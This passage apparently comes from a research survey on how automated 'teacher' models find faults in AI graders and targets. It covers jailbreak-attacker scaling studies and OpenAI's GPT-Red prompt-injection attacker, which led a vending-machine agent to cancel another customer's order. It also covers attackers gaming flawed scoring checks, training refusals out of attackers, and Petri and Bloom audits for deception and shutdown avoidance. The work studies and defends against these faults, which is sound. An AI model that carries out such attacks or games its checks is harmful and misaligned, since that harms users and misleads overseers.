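Experts, however, have to supply new ideas, not just choose among the teacher's. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of how language models generate hypotheses, reports that people and models together produce better and more novel hypotheses than either does alone. One study it covers, involving more than 100 language-processing researchers, compared human ideas, model ideas, and model ideas that people had reranked. Human reviewers rated the reranked ideas best. The study tested research ideas, not suspected biases, and reranking can't add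 anything the model left out. A developer who asks experts only to review the teacher's list will get a better-ordered list that still lacks the biases the teacher missed.

### Candidates from the target's mistakes

Another approach is to look for patterns in the target's errors. Bias-to-Text, an earlier method for image classifiers, uses a captioning model to describe the misclassified images and then extracts common keywords from the captions. It keeps the keywords that fit the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. The target's errors determine which images are captioned, but the keywords still come from the captioning model.

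Guimard and colleagues compared Bias-to-Text with their own method, in which a teacher model proposes the biases. On CelebA, Bias-to-Text found 4.5% of the known biases with the right direction, while the teacher-based method found 10.8% to 12.3%, depending on the source of the images. On ImageNet-X, Bias-to-Text found 2.1% to 2.6% and the teacher-based method found 7.5% to 11.2%. The teacher-based method did better even though only Bias-to-Text had labelled images to work from.

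The advantage was more in naming the relevant factors than in measuring them. On ImageNet-X, the searches based on the teacher's proposals got the direction of a matched bias right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Captions may also be an unusually poor way to mine mistakes, because they mention only what is prominent in a picture. Guimard and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary. A teacher can suggest biases that the dataset doesn't contain, and the target's mistakes can reveal biases that the teacher wouldn't expect.

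For language models, *RewardExplainer* starts from pairs of answers that the target reward model has already scored. A smaller model proposes behaviours that might explain each difference in score. Two counterfactual tests add each behaviour to the lower-scored answer and remove it from the higher-scored one. A candidate passes both if adding it raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Further training makes the smaller model more likely to propose the kinds of candidates that passed. After this training, 38% to 48% of its candidates passed both tests across three reward models, compared with 35% to 38% of those GPT-4o proposed directly.

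Feedback from the target makes proposals more accurate but not necessarily more complete, because a model could achieve a high pass rate by suggesting the same few obvious behaviours for every pair. GPT-4o also still influences the proposals, because the smaller model was first trained on GPT-4o's explanations and learned from them what sort of behaviour to look for.

### Candidates from statistical features

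Statistical methods can select a pattern before any model describes it. Movva and colleagues introduced one such method, HypotheSAEs, in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains its three steps. A sparse autoencoder first breaks each text into features. A regression then selects the features that best predict an outcome. Last, a language model reads texts in which a selected feature is strongly active and texts in which it is absent, and describes the difference.

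If the outcome is a grader's verdict, the selected features are candidate biases. Wedgwood and colleagues use much the same logic to search for graders' preferences. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues seek readable descriptions of what preference datasets contain. Developers train reward models on this kind of data, so a pattern in it may become a bias in the resulting model.

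In this approach, the language model can misname a feature but can't remove it from the list. Suppose a feature is active in answers with numbered steps, and the model labels it "clarity". The developer can reread the texts and correct the label. The mistake is more serious if a teacher then writes validation tests from the label, because the teacher will make answers clearer without adding numbered steps, and the real preference for numbered steps may fail the test.

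*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the method with language models that generate the hypotheses themselves. The task was to describe how one model's responses differ from those of others. In three comparisons involving several models, the autoencoder's hypotheses were valid more often and had higher coverage, which is the share of the target model's responses that at least one hypothesis distinguishes. Coverage does not measure the share of real faults found. In three comparisons between only two models, the methods produced valid hypotheses about equally often, and the autoencoder's coverage was similar or slightly worse. The results suggest that statistical selection helps most when there is too much text for a language model to compare by reading.

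It's less clear that these methods find biases nobody would have guessed. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes the hypotheses from published applications as "more intuitive than surprising" and identifies the main benefit as a more systematic search. The patterns may already be familiar, or the language model may be giving unfamiliar ones familiar names.

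Statistical selection can also miss biases. It can't find a preference about something that never varies in the dataset, and *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that many true causal hypotheses may not show up in raw correlations. For example, a grader might favour both confident answers and long ones. If the confident answers in the dataset are usually shorter, the two preferences could cancel out and the regression might select neither. A teacher that proposed confidence as a candidate bias could rewrite answers to change only how confident they sound, and would have a better chance of finding the bias.

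## Whether a stronger teacher solves the problem

If a teacher misses biases or writes poor tests, a developer can try a more capable one. The BiasScope runs with two OpenAI teachers gave a hint that this helps, but they covered only two targets. Much more data comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something it would normally refuse. Stronger attackers in these studies succeed far more often against the same target. But the attackers nearly always receive a list of behaviours to look for, so their success doesn't show that a stronger teacher would think of more faults.

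### More than 600 pairs of models

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 attackers against 29 targets. The attackers were open models from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The targets also included commercial models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each attacker used four published jailbreak methods to try to elicit the first 50 harmful behaviours in HarmBench. It had up to 25 attempts at each behaviour and needed only one to succeed. For each attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the best method.

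They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from physics to psychology. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score (rank correlation above 0.84). Success also depended on the target's score and fell quickly once the target was more capable than the attacker.

To combine the two scores, the researchers used the logit, log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50% and stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is the difference between the two logits:

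gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a line for each target. The median line, which leaves out four unusually robust Llama models, is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Converting this back to percentages gives an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. For example, an attacker that scores 62%, about the level of the strongest one in the study, has a logit of 0.49, and a target that scores 80% has a logit of 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The formula then gives −2.34, or a success rate of about 9%. The table shows other combinations.

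| Attacker's exam score | Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
| 62% | 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 62% | 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 80% | +0.81 | 65% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since no attacker in the study scored that high. But they show why a low success rate is hard to interpret. Against the target that scores 80%, the attack success rate is 9%, 31% or 65%, depending on the attacker. A developer who tried only the weakest attacker might call the target safe, although a stronger attacker could break it on most of the behaviours.

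A low attack success rate is better evidence of a robust target when the attacker is the stronger model. The four early Llama models resisted far more capable attackers, so weak attackers can't explain their low rates. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that unusually heavy safety training does. Part of that robustness may be overcaution, since the Llama 2 models sometimes refused harmless requests too.

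The attacker can also affect a method's reputation. Crescendo, one of the four methods, had strong results in its original paper, which used GPT-4 as the attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues gave all four methods the same attackers and the same number of queries, Crescendo did worse overall than two older methods. They attribute its original success to GPT-4. A reader comparing published success rates could easily have mistaken the attacker's ability for the method's.

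A better judge helped much less. During an attack, a judge scores each attempt and gives the attacker feedback. Panfilov and colleagues tested different judges with the same two attackers. When they counted all 25 attempts, the success rate hardly changed. When they counted only the attempt that the judge ranked highest, stronger judges raised the success rate because they picked better attempts. So a strong judge matters if developers keep only one attempt, but they can get the same benefit by scoring every attempt afterwards.

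The exam score may also be a poor measure of attacking ability. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro, such as psychology, than with scores on the science and engineering parts. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attackers rely on persuasion, though they note that the correlation doesn't establish this and that a multiple-choice exam doesn't directly test persuasion.

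The models in this study are now old, with most attackers from 2024 or earlier and the newest targets from the first half of 2025. There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond the models used to find it, because the curve for the Qwen2.5 targets closely matched the results for Gemini and OpenAI models that the researchers had left out of the fit. However, those models were all more capable than every attacker, so they tested only the low end of the curve. The capability gap will also be harder to measure for newer models, whose exam scores are bunched near the top. On the logit scale, a move from 95% to 97% equals a move from 50% to 63%, so a few faulty exam questions could noticeably change the prediction.

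### Teachers that decline to write tests

A teacher may refuse to write a test even if it is able to. Companies train most public models to turn down harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak looks like one. Earlier researchers mostly chose attackers with little safety training for this reason, according to Panfilov and colleagues, who instead trained the refusals out of their attackers using about 1,500 harmful examples. Their curve therefore shows how well a model attacks once it no longer refuses. A developer whose teacher is a commercial model usually can't retrain it this way, and so may do worse than the curve predicts.

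Refusals are most misleading when they depend on the topic. Suppose a developer plans 100 tests on medical advice and 100 on weapons, and the target would fail 20% of each. If the teacher writes all the medical tests but only ten of the weapons tests, the report will contain about 20 medical failures and two weapons failures. A reader could conclude that the target is much safer on weapons. Reporting failures as a share of the tests written would help, but ten tests are too few for a reliable estimate, and the ten that the teacher did write are probably the mildest. The developer can show the gap by publishing the number of refused tests for each topic.

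Tool builders deal with refusals in several ways. *Bloom*, Anthropic's tool for measuring how often a model shows a behaviour that the researcher specifies, has one model explain the behaviour and why it matters scientifically. It then shows this explanation to the models at later stages, partly to prevent refusals (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn an ordinary safety-trained model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, into an effective attacker. Users of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of Petri, may also have their accounts blocked by model providers if they send too many harmful requests.

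A teacher can also change a test without refusing to write it. Padmakumar and colleagues had a larger Qwen model turn general goals into detailed instructions for the attacker. For some goals, the instructions strayed so far from the original that neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded. In one case, the instructions did not fully specify the output format that the program checking the target's answers looked for. Because the attacker had been pursuing the wrong goal, its success rate of zero was not the sign of a safe target that it would normally be.

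### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a newer and much stronger attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from GPT-5.5 and trained it mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material a model reads while it works, such as an email or web page. They used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

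They trained it through self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task for the defending model, such as searching the web, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to leak private data. The attacker may change only a limited part of what the defender reads. It tries drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing the task. As each side improves, the other has to find better strategies.

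Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by taking scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection competition, removing the competitors' attacks, and having models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the competitors when it wrote a single attack without practice, and better when it could try drafts on the target first. GPT-Red found working attacks in far more scenarios than the competitors did.

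In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a coding agent in ten new tasks. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept succeeding. Each attacker ran three times, so the difference is unlikely to come from a single lucky run. OpenAI also had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, which were to lower a price, order a new item to sell cheaply and cancel another customer's order.

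These results suggest that general ability may not be enough to make a good attacker. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, and its training included ordinary tasks to preserve its other skills, so the two would probably get similar exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues' formula would then predict similar success rates, but GPT-Red did much better. The researchers had warned that their measure might not capture a model specially trained to attack. For a developer choosing a teacher, training for the particular job may therefore matter more than having a newer general model.

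GPT-Red also worked on targets it hadn't trained against. Wallace and colleagues took attacks from its training and replayed them on earlier GPT-5 models, where some succeeded almost twice as often. That is encouraging, but older models from the same company are a fairly easy test of generalisation. All the named targets in these experiments were OpenAI models, so the results don't show how well GPT-Red would do against Claude or Gemini.

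The search found at least one serious weakness that earlier safety training had not fixed. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had trained to put its developers' instructions above those of outsiders, resisted one family of GPT-Red's attacks only 5.2% of the time. This is better evidence of discovery than a higher success rate on familiar attacks. But a separate research team found the same family at about the same time, so people could find it too. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. Their competition test couldn't show this because the scenarios and goals were fixed before GPT-Red began.

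OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, after which GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in the competition scenarios. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, so this low rate is better evidence of robustness than the same rate from an untrained attacker would be. But because GPT-5.6 was trained against GPT-Red specifically, the rate may not hold for an attacker that uses different methods.

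### What an attacker learns from its reward

An attacker that trains alone can become more successful by repeating itself, as Perez and colleagues' most aggressive teacher did. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar tendency in much newer models. When they trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it had practised on. It did worse against other defenders than an attacker trained through self-play, and was more likely to settle on a few strategies.

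Self-play against a single defender often led to the same narrowing. Using several defenders helped, because an attack that broke one did not necessarily break the rest. In one run, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had found weaknesses specific to each model. This supports the view that findings reflect the target, since an attacker that relied on one trick would have produced attacks that worked about equally well on all the defenders or on none.

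Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's attacks as highly diverse, based on reading examples. Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity. They trained Qwen3-8B as an attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed target and held back a separate set of goals for testing. The best version raised the success rate from 33.89% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on the new goals. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals, so the attacker that did best on the training goals wasn't the best on the new ones. For some of the new goals, success peaked early and then fell as training continued.

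To measure diversity, the researchers converted each successful attack into an embedding and calculated the average similarity between pairs of attacks on the same goal:

average similarity = sum of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs / number of pairs

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two attacks, and a lower average means more diversity. Reinforcement learning made the attacker much more effective, but the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained versions.

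However, the loss was small, and average similarity doesn't measure how many distinct attacks an attacker finds. If two attackers have the same average similarity but one succeeds more than twice as often, it may well find more distinct attacks. Among the trained versions, the more successful ones also tended to be more diverse. The measure has a bigger weakness for fault-finding because it compares the wording of attacks, and very different prompts can exploit the same flaw just as similar prompts can expose different ones.

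Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for differing from the untrained model. In one setup, this slightly lowered success on the training goals but improved both diversity and success on new goals. In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. They couldn't explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to explore other settings, so a diversity reward looks promising but unreliable.

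Much of the variety in these attacks came from the attacker's prompts. For each goal, the larger Qwen model supplied 100 specific examples and 20 ways to disguise a request, and each prompt included one of each. The attacker tended to use what it was given, so an idea missing from the larger model's lists had much less chance of appearing in the attacks, however well the attacker learned to write them.

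A better attacker can also be better at exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In an example from Wallace and colleagues, the target must not use Unicode symbols. The attacker asks for an answer in Chinese, and the checking program counts the characters as a violation. They say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. In early experiments by Padmakumar and colleagues, an attacker trained on malware learned to make vague requests for a security script, because the detector counted any code as a success. Both exploits would add false findings to the report. Training made them more likely, because the attacker earned the same reward for a scoring mistake as for a real failure by the target.

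Padmakumar and colleagues saw little of this when they trained on many goals at once and had a model judge the answers against a list of questions. Better scoring rules may therefore prevent more of these artefacts than a different attacker would.

### Changing the auditor in Petri and Bloom

Petri and Bloom search for faults beyond jailbreaks, including flattery, deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. In Petri, people write "seed instructions" that describe a situation for the auditor to explore. The seed can be a single paragraph, and the auditor invents the user, the target's instructions and the details of the scene. In Bloom, a researcher describes one behaviour and can add example conversations. Models then expand on the description, invent scenarios, play them out and score the results. The researcher can assign a different model to each stage.

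Gupta and colleagues tested how much the results depend on which model plays out the scenarios. They gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave oddly, such as becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios and judged every conversation, while the researchers varied which of four models played out the scenarios. With GPT-5 in that role, the altered and normal models differed by only about one point on a ten-point scale for growing enthusiasm, compared with about six points with the other three. A developer who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the altered model was almost normal.

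GPT-5 was a capable model, so general ability doesn't explain its poor result. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that Opus 4.1 was best at drawing out behaviour in conversation, while GPT-5 was better at simulating complex technical settings such as coding. But the experiment may have favoured Opus 4.1, because it wrote the scenarios, acted as the judge, and belonged to the same family as the altered models. A test in which GPT-5 also wrote the scenarios would show whether it does better with its own material.

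The judge seems fairly trustworthy by comparison. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 conversations by hand and compared their scores with those of eleven models. Opus 4.1 agreed with them most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Gupta's team had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably gave both an advantage. Forty conversations are also too few to detect a modest tendency to score one company's models more leniently.

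Better tests don't always elicit more misbehaviour. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many seeds and added a model that sends unrealistic messages back to the auditor for revision. With both changes, Claude models remarked less often that they were in a test, with a median reduction of 47%. But several targets also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. When Anthropic's researchers read the conversations, they found that some targets had missed the opportunity to misbehave, which now appeared later and among more ordinary material. A lower score after such a change could mean that the target behaved well or that it never noticed the opportunity.

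### Auditors that test their own family

When Anthropic introduced Petri, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, slightly ahead of GPT-5. Anthropic called the evaluation "very provisional" and acknowledged that using current AI systems as auditors limits what the tests can find. Petri 2.0 used two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each auditor ran all 181 seeds on each target, and all three judges scored the resulting 362 conversations for each target.

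Averaging scores from different companies' auditors weakens any favouritism. If the Claude auditor lowered Claude models' scores by 0.1 and the GPT auditor had no such effect, the average would fall by only 0.05. But averaging doesn't remove the effect or show how large it is. The two best targets in Petri 2.0 were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from companies that supplied the auditors. They may well have been the safest models, since both companies had worked on these behaviours and newer models generally did better than older ones. Separate scores for each auditor would help show whether favouritism played a part, because it should make each company's models look better with their own auditor than with the other.

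Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, so that people will see the results as neutral. Version 3.0 separates the auditor from the target in the software, which makes each easier to modify. Independent management prevents a company from adjusting the tool in its own favour, but it doesn't change how the auditor model behaves. Users choose the auditor, target and judge separately, so they can still use one company's models for all three.

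In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tested whether removing suspicious examples from training data would make the resulting model behave better. They trained GPT-4.1 on four versions of a set of ordinary chatbot conversations, one of them unfiltered, and audited the results with Petri, using GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge. GPT-5.5 ran 1,500 audits for each version, 100 on each of fifteen kinds of misbehaviour.

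On a scale from 1 to 10, the original GPT-4.1 had an average score of 2.82, and the four retrained versions scored between 2.91 and 3.04. With 1,500 audits each, these small increases might seem reliable. But scores for the same kind of misbehaviour tend to resemble one another, so the audits aren't independent. When Chen and colleagues allowed for this, the margins of error became 2.6 to 3.3 times wider, and none of the increases could be distinguished from zero. Since the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the 1,500 audits were about as informative as 140 to 220 independent ones:

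1,500 / 3.3² ≈ 140 and 1,500 / 2.6² ≈ 220

Auditing new behaviours would therefore add more than further audits of the same fifteen. A stronger auditor wouldn't solve this problem unless it also widened the range of behaviours.

The results also varied with the length of the audits. In audits of up to 30 turns, the model trained on data filtered with the researchers' own method scored 0.09 points above the original, compared with 0.13 for the model trained on unfiltered data. In audits of up to 10 turns, the differences were 0.31 and 0.26, so the apparent benefit of filtering disappeared. Chen and colleagues suggest that short conversations may not put enough pressure on the target for its tendencies to show. They also had incomplete data for the shorter audits, and differences this small may be due to chance.

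Using one company's models throughout probably had little effect on the comparison between versions. If GPT-5.5 scores OpenAI models leniently in general, it should do so about equally for all five versions of GPT-4.1. The larger risk is that it missed the same fault in every version. On multiple-choice questions, the model trained on unfiltered data chose the misaligned answer about 1.3 percentage points more often than the original. The audits didn't confirm that increase, perhaps because it was too small to affect conversations or because GPT-5.5 failed to bring it out. Repeating the audits with another company's model would help test the second explanation.

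### Who supplies the ideas

There is good evidence that a stronger teacher helps once someone has chosen a behaviour to look for. A stronger or better-trained attacker usually writes more effective tests and needs fewer attempts, which raises the probability, in the chain described earlier, that a proposed fault gets a valid test. These studies mostly leave the first step, choosing the behaviour, to people. Panfilov and colleagues took their 50 behaviours from HarmBench, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red its goals, and Bloom starts from a researcher's description.

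Petri's developers also rely heavily on people at this step. Anthropic's researchers say they spend most of their time on new seeds brainstorming a wide range of possible behaviours. They draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and they include situations that matter only for more capable future models. Petri 2.0 added 70 seeds this way. One reason for relying on people, according to a summary of the 2025 technical report *Petri*, is that models at the time struggled to invent realistic scenarios from scratch. Newer models may be better at it.

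People can narrow the search too. Anthropic recommends trying draft seeds on a few models, including older ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to find out whether a seed can provoke misbehavior, but researchers who discard the seeds that provoke none may lose some that would have exposed a fault found only in newer models.

Gupta and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of how the teacher affects the range of scenarios. They had several models write questions for a test of political bias and classified the questions by political slant. Opus 4.1 wrote 100 questions as a baseline. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. A target that misbehaves only when a user is angry about politics could look unbiased when tested with GPT-5's questions and biased when tested with Grok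 4's, even if both sets were well written.

Changing how much the model reasoned before writing made no meaningful difference to the mix of questions. Letting it search the web made the questions more neutral, and showing it politically charged examples led it to write charged questions on both sides. More reasoning is only one way to strengthen a teacher, and this was one topic, so a much more capable model might still think of scenarios that Opus 4.1 wouldn't. But for widening the range of tests, these results favour changing the examples or the teacher over having the same teacher reason for longer.

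## What happens when findings become training data and benchmarks

Developers can turn a teacher's findings into a benchmark for grading models the teacher never examined, or into training data for repairing the target. They can also train an attacker and a defender against each other, so that the failures in one round shape the tests in the next. All of these uses leave out the faults the teacher missed, and they may spread its tendencies to models and scores that nobody connects with the teacher.

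### From 620 questions to JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues built a harder version of JudgeBench, the dataset BiasScope uses for validation. They chose ten biases that BiasScope found in Qwen2.5-1.5B and made ten biased versions of each of the 620 wrong answers, 6,200 in all. Another Alibaba model, Qwen3-32B, graded every pair twice, once with the answers in each order. The researchers kept the 1,341 pairs that it got wrong both times. Human checkers then removed 163 pairs in which both answers reached the same result, leaving the 1,178 pairs of JudgeBench-Pro.

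The human check was important because pairs in which a rewrite had accidentally corrected the wrong answer were more likely to pass the filter. These 163 faulty pairs made up 12% of those that passed. At least two people checked each pair, and their agreement was very high (0.92, where 1 is perfect). For code and open-ended questions, they also consulted three models, two of which, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were later evaluated on the finished test. According to the paper, the checkers also verified that bias had caused the errors, but the procedure it describes compares the correctness of the answers, which can't show why Qwen3-32B preferred the wrong one.

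| Grader | Errors on JudgeBench | Errors on JudgeBench-Pro | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 74.7% | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4% | 67.5% | 30.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 27.4% | 56.0% | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4% | 47.5% | 24.1 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9% | 20.4% | 8.5 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that a cheap search of small open models can uncover biases that also matter for commercial ones, and the results offer some support. Qwen2.5-1.5B grades little better than chance, so its list of 48 biases could easily have been quirks of that model alone. But GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in about three-quarters of the new pairs, far more often than it would have by guessing. Both GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B evidently favor something in those answers.

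The ten biases may not explain the higher error rate on the new benchmark, because it differs from the old one in two ways. The teacher rewrote the wrong answers, and the filter then kept only the 22% of pairs that Qwen3-32B misjudged. If the rewriting had no effect, and GPT-4o misjudged 75% of the pairs the filter kept and 26% of the rest, its error rate would be about 37% on the full set and 75% on the filtered one, almost exactly the reported figures. Qwen3-32B could plausibly misjudge 22% of unaltered pairs, since the smaller Qwen3-8B misjudges 37%.

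Lai and colleagues could separate the two effects by having GPT-4o grade the original versions of the same 1,178 pairs, or all 6,200 rewrites. Without at least one of these results, the 38-point rise can't be used as a measure of bias. The pairs also come from at most 620 questions, so one question with a convincing wrong answer can count up to ten times.

The results for Doubao, a ByteDance model, suggest that these weaknesses are not universal. On the reasoning questions, its error rate fell from 5.3% to 2.0%, while GPT-4o's rose from 42.3% to 80.7%. All five graders date from 2024 or 2025, and there seem to be no published JudgeBench-Pro scores for 2026 models, which might do as well as Doubao or better. Even a perfect score would show only that a grader resists these rewrites, since the benchmark doesn't test for biases beyond its ten. The filter also removed any rewrite that would have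 fooled GPT-4o but not Qwen3-32B.

### Training on the biases that BiasScope found

Lai and colleagues also used the findings to retrain two of their targets with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The answer pairs came from the public dataset UltraFeedback. In the augmented version, Qwen2.5-72B made the examples harder by rewriting answers to display the biases that BiasScope had found. The table gives error rates on RewardBench.

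| Target | Training data | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 16.1% | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Bias-augmented | 5.1% | 20.2% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 22.2% | 13.5% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 21.8% | 17.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Bias-augmented | 18.1% | 15.4% | 20.3% |

Models retrained on the augmented data scored higher than those retrained on the original data, by 7.3 points for Mistral and 2.9 for Llama, but retraining on the original data had made both models worse. Compared with no retraining, the augmented data improved scores by only 1.0 and 1.2 points, or about 30 to 36 of RewardBench's 2,985 pairs. These gains came mostly from reasoning questions. Both models made more mistakes on safety than they had before retraining, so a developer who needed a grader for harmful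 content would have been better off not retraining either model.

The paper's baseline error rates are also inconsistent. In its check on answer length, the paper reports error rates on unaltered RewardBench answers of 34.7% for Mistral and 24.9% for Llama, compared with 14.3% and 21.5% elsewhere in the paper. A different prompt or a subset of the questions might account for this, but the paper gives no explanation. The difference for Mistral is about twenty times the gain from retraining.

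Even a larger gain would be weak evidence about biases the teacher had missed. BiasScope found its biases by studying mistakes on RewardBench, so an improvement there is easier to achieve than one on unfamiliar questions. Lai and colleagues don't report how the retrained models handle biased rewrites, so it isn't clear that the named biases shrank. General practice with persuasive wrong answers might have produced the same gain. The augmented data also contain no examples designed to correct a bias the teacher never noticed, so the overall error rate can fall while that bias remains.

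Retraining could also create new faults. If elaborate answers in the training data are usually wrong, the grader may learn to penalise elaboration even when it helps, much as some newer reward models penalise length. Lai and colleagues did not test for this.

### A teacher's preferences in a student's verdicts

Developers often train a small grader on the verdicts of a larger one to save money. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the small grader can learn to favor the larger model's own answers. They call this *teacher preference bias*.

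They trained Mistral-7B on pairs of answers, along with verdicts and written explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They then tested each version on pairs in which another model had written the better answer and GPT-4 had written the worse one, following instructions to go off topic or include errors. A grader with a strong preference for GPT-4's writing should do badly on this test. The table shows how often each version chose the better answer.

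| Training data | Taught by GPT-3.5 | Taught by GPT-4 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJ, all pairs | 26.9% | 18.2% | 8.7 |
| AutoJ, only pairs with matching verdicts | 23.0% | 18.0% | 5.0 |
| Preference Collection, all pairs | 31.4% | 25.3% | 6.1 |
| Preference Collection, only pairs with matching verdicts | 32.0% | 24.7% | 7.3 |

GPT-4's student models did worse in every row, though they matched human preferences slightly better on ordinary benchmarks. A developer who looked only at those benchmarks would choose GPT-4 as the teacher and miss the worse results.

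In the rows with matching verdicts, the two teachers agreed on every winner, so these rows show that the explanations carry some of the bias. Liu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts contribute too. The evidence for that is mixed, because the gap narrowed on AutoJ when the verdicts matched but widened on Preference Collection.

Even before this training, Mistral chose the better answer on this test only 32.2% of the time. GPT-4's answers may be polished enough to hide their flaws, so some of these errors may not reflect a bias toward GPT-4. The experiment also covers only one strong teacher.

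The remedy was a second model, called the assistant. It helps filter out doubtful verdicts, then lists serious flaws in both answers and revises GPT-4's explanation to account for them. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, the student's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, though it still chose the flawed GPT-4 answer most of the time. Filtering the verdicts alone raised accuracy to 27.4%, and revising the explanations alone raised it to 33.5%.

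### Preference leakage

A related problem arises when a teacher writes training answers for a model and later judges that model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the resulting students against each other.

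Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If WR(i, j) is the share of contests that student i wins when model j judges, student i's part of the score is

advantage(i) = [WR(i, i) − average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j)] / average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j)

The leakage score is the mean of the two students' advantages. For example, if each student wins 60% of contests under its own teacher and 40% under the other, each advantage is (60 − 50)/50, and the score is 20%.

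| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences even though different companies made them, and each would then rate the other's student about as highly as its own. The score only compares judges with each other, so it can't be used to tell which judge is biased. A fair judge paired with a biased one would also produce a positive score.

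For the first pair of teachers and the Mistral students, Li and colleagues varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the answers. The average score was 23.6% when the same model did both, 8.9% when the judge was a close relative of the writer, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o, and 2.8% when it was a more distant one. Using another version of the teacher as the judge therefore reduces the problem but may not remove it.

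The preference also persisted after a second round of training. Li and colleagues had a trained student write answers to new prompts, then trained a fresh model on them, so the fresh model never saw an answer written directly by the teacher that judged it. The original teachers still favoured these "grandchildren", with a score of 22.3%, almost as high as in the first generation.

Writing style seems to be one route. In a slightly different setup, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether an answer came from its student would be a poor safeguard.

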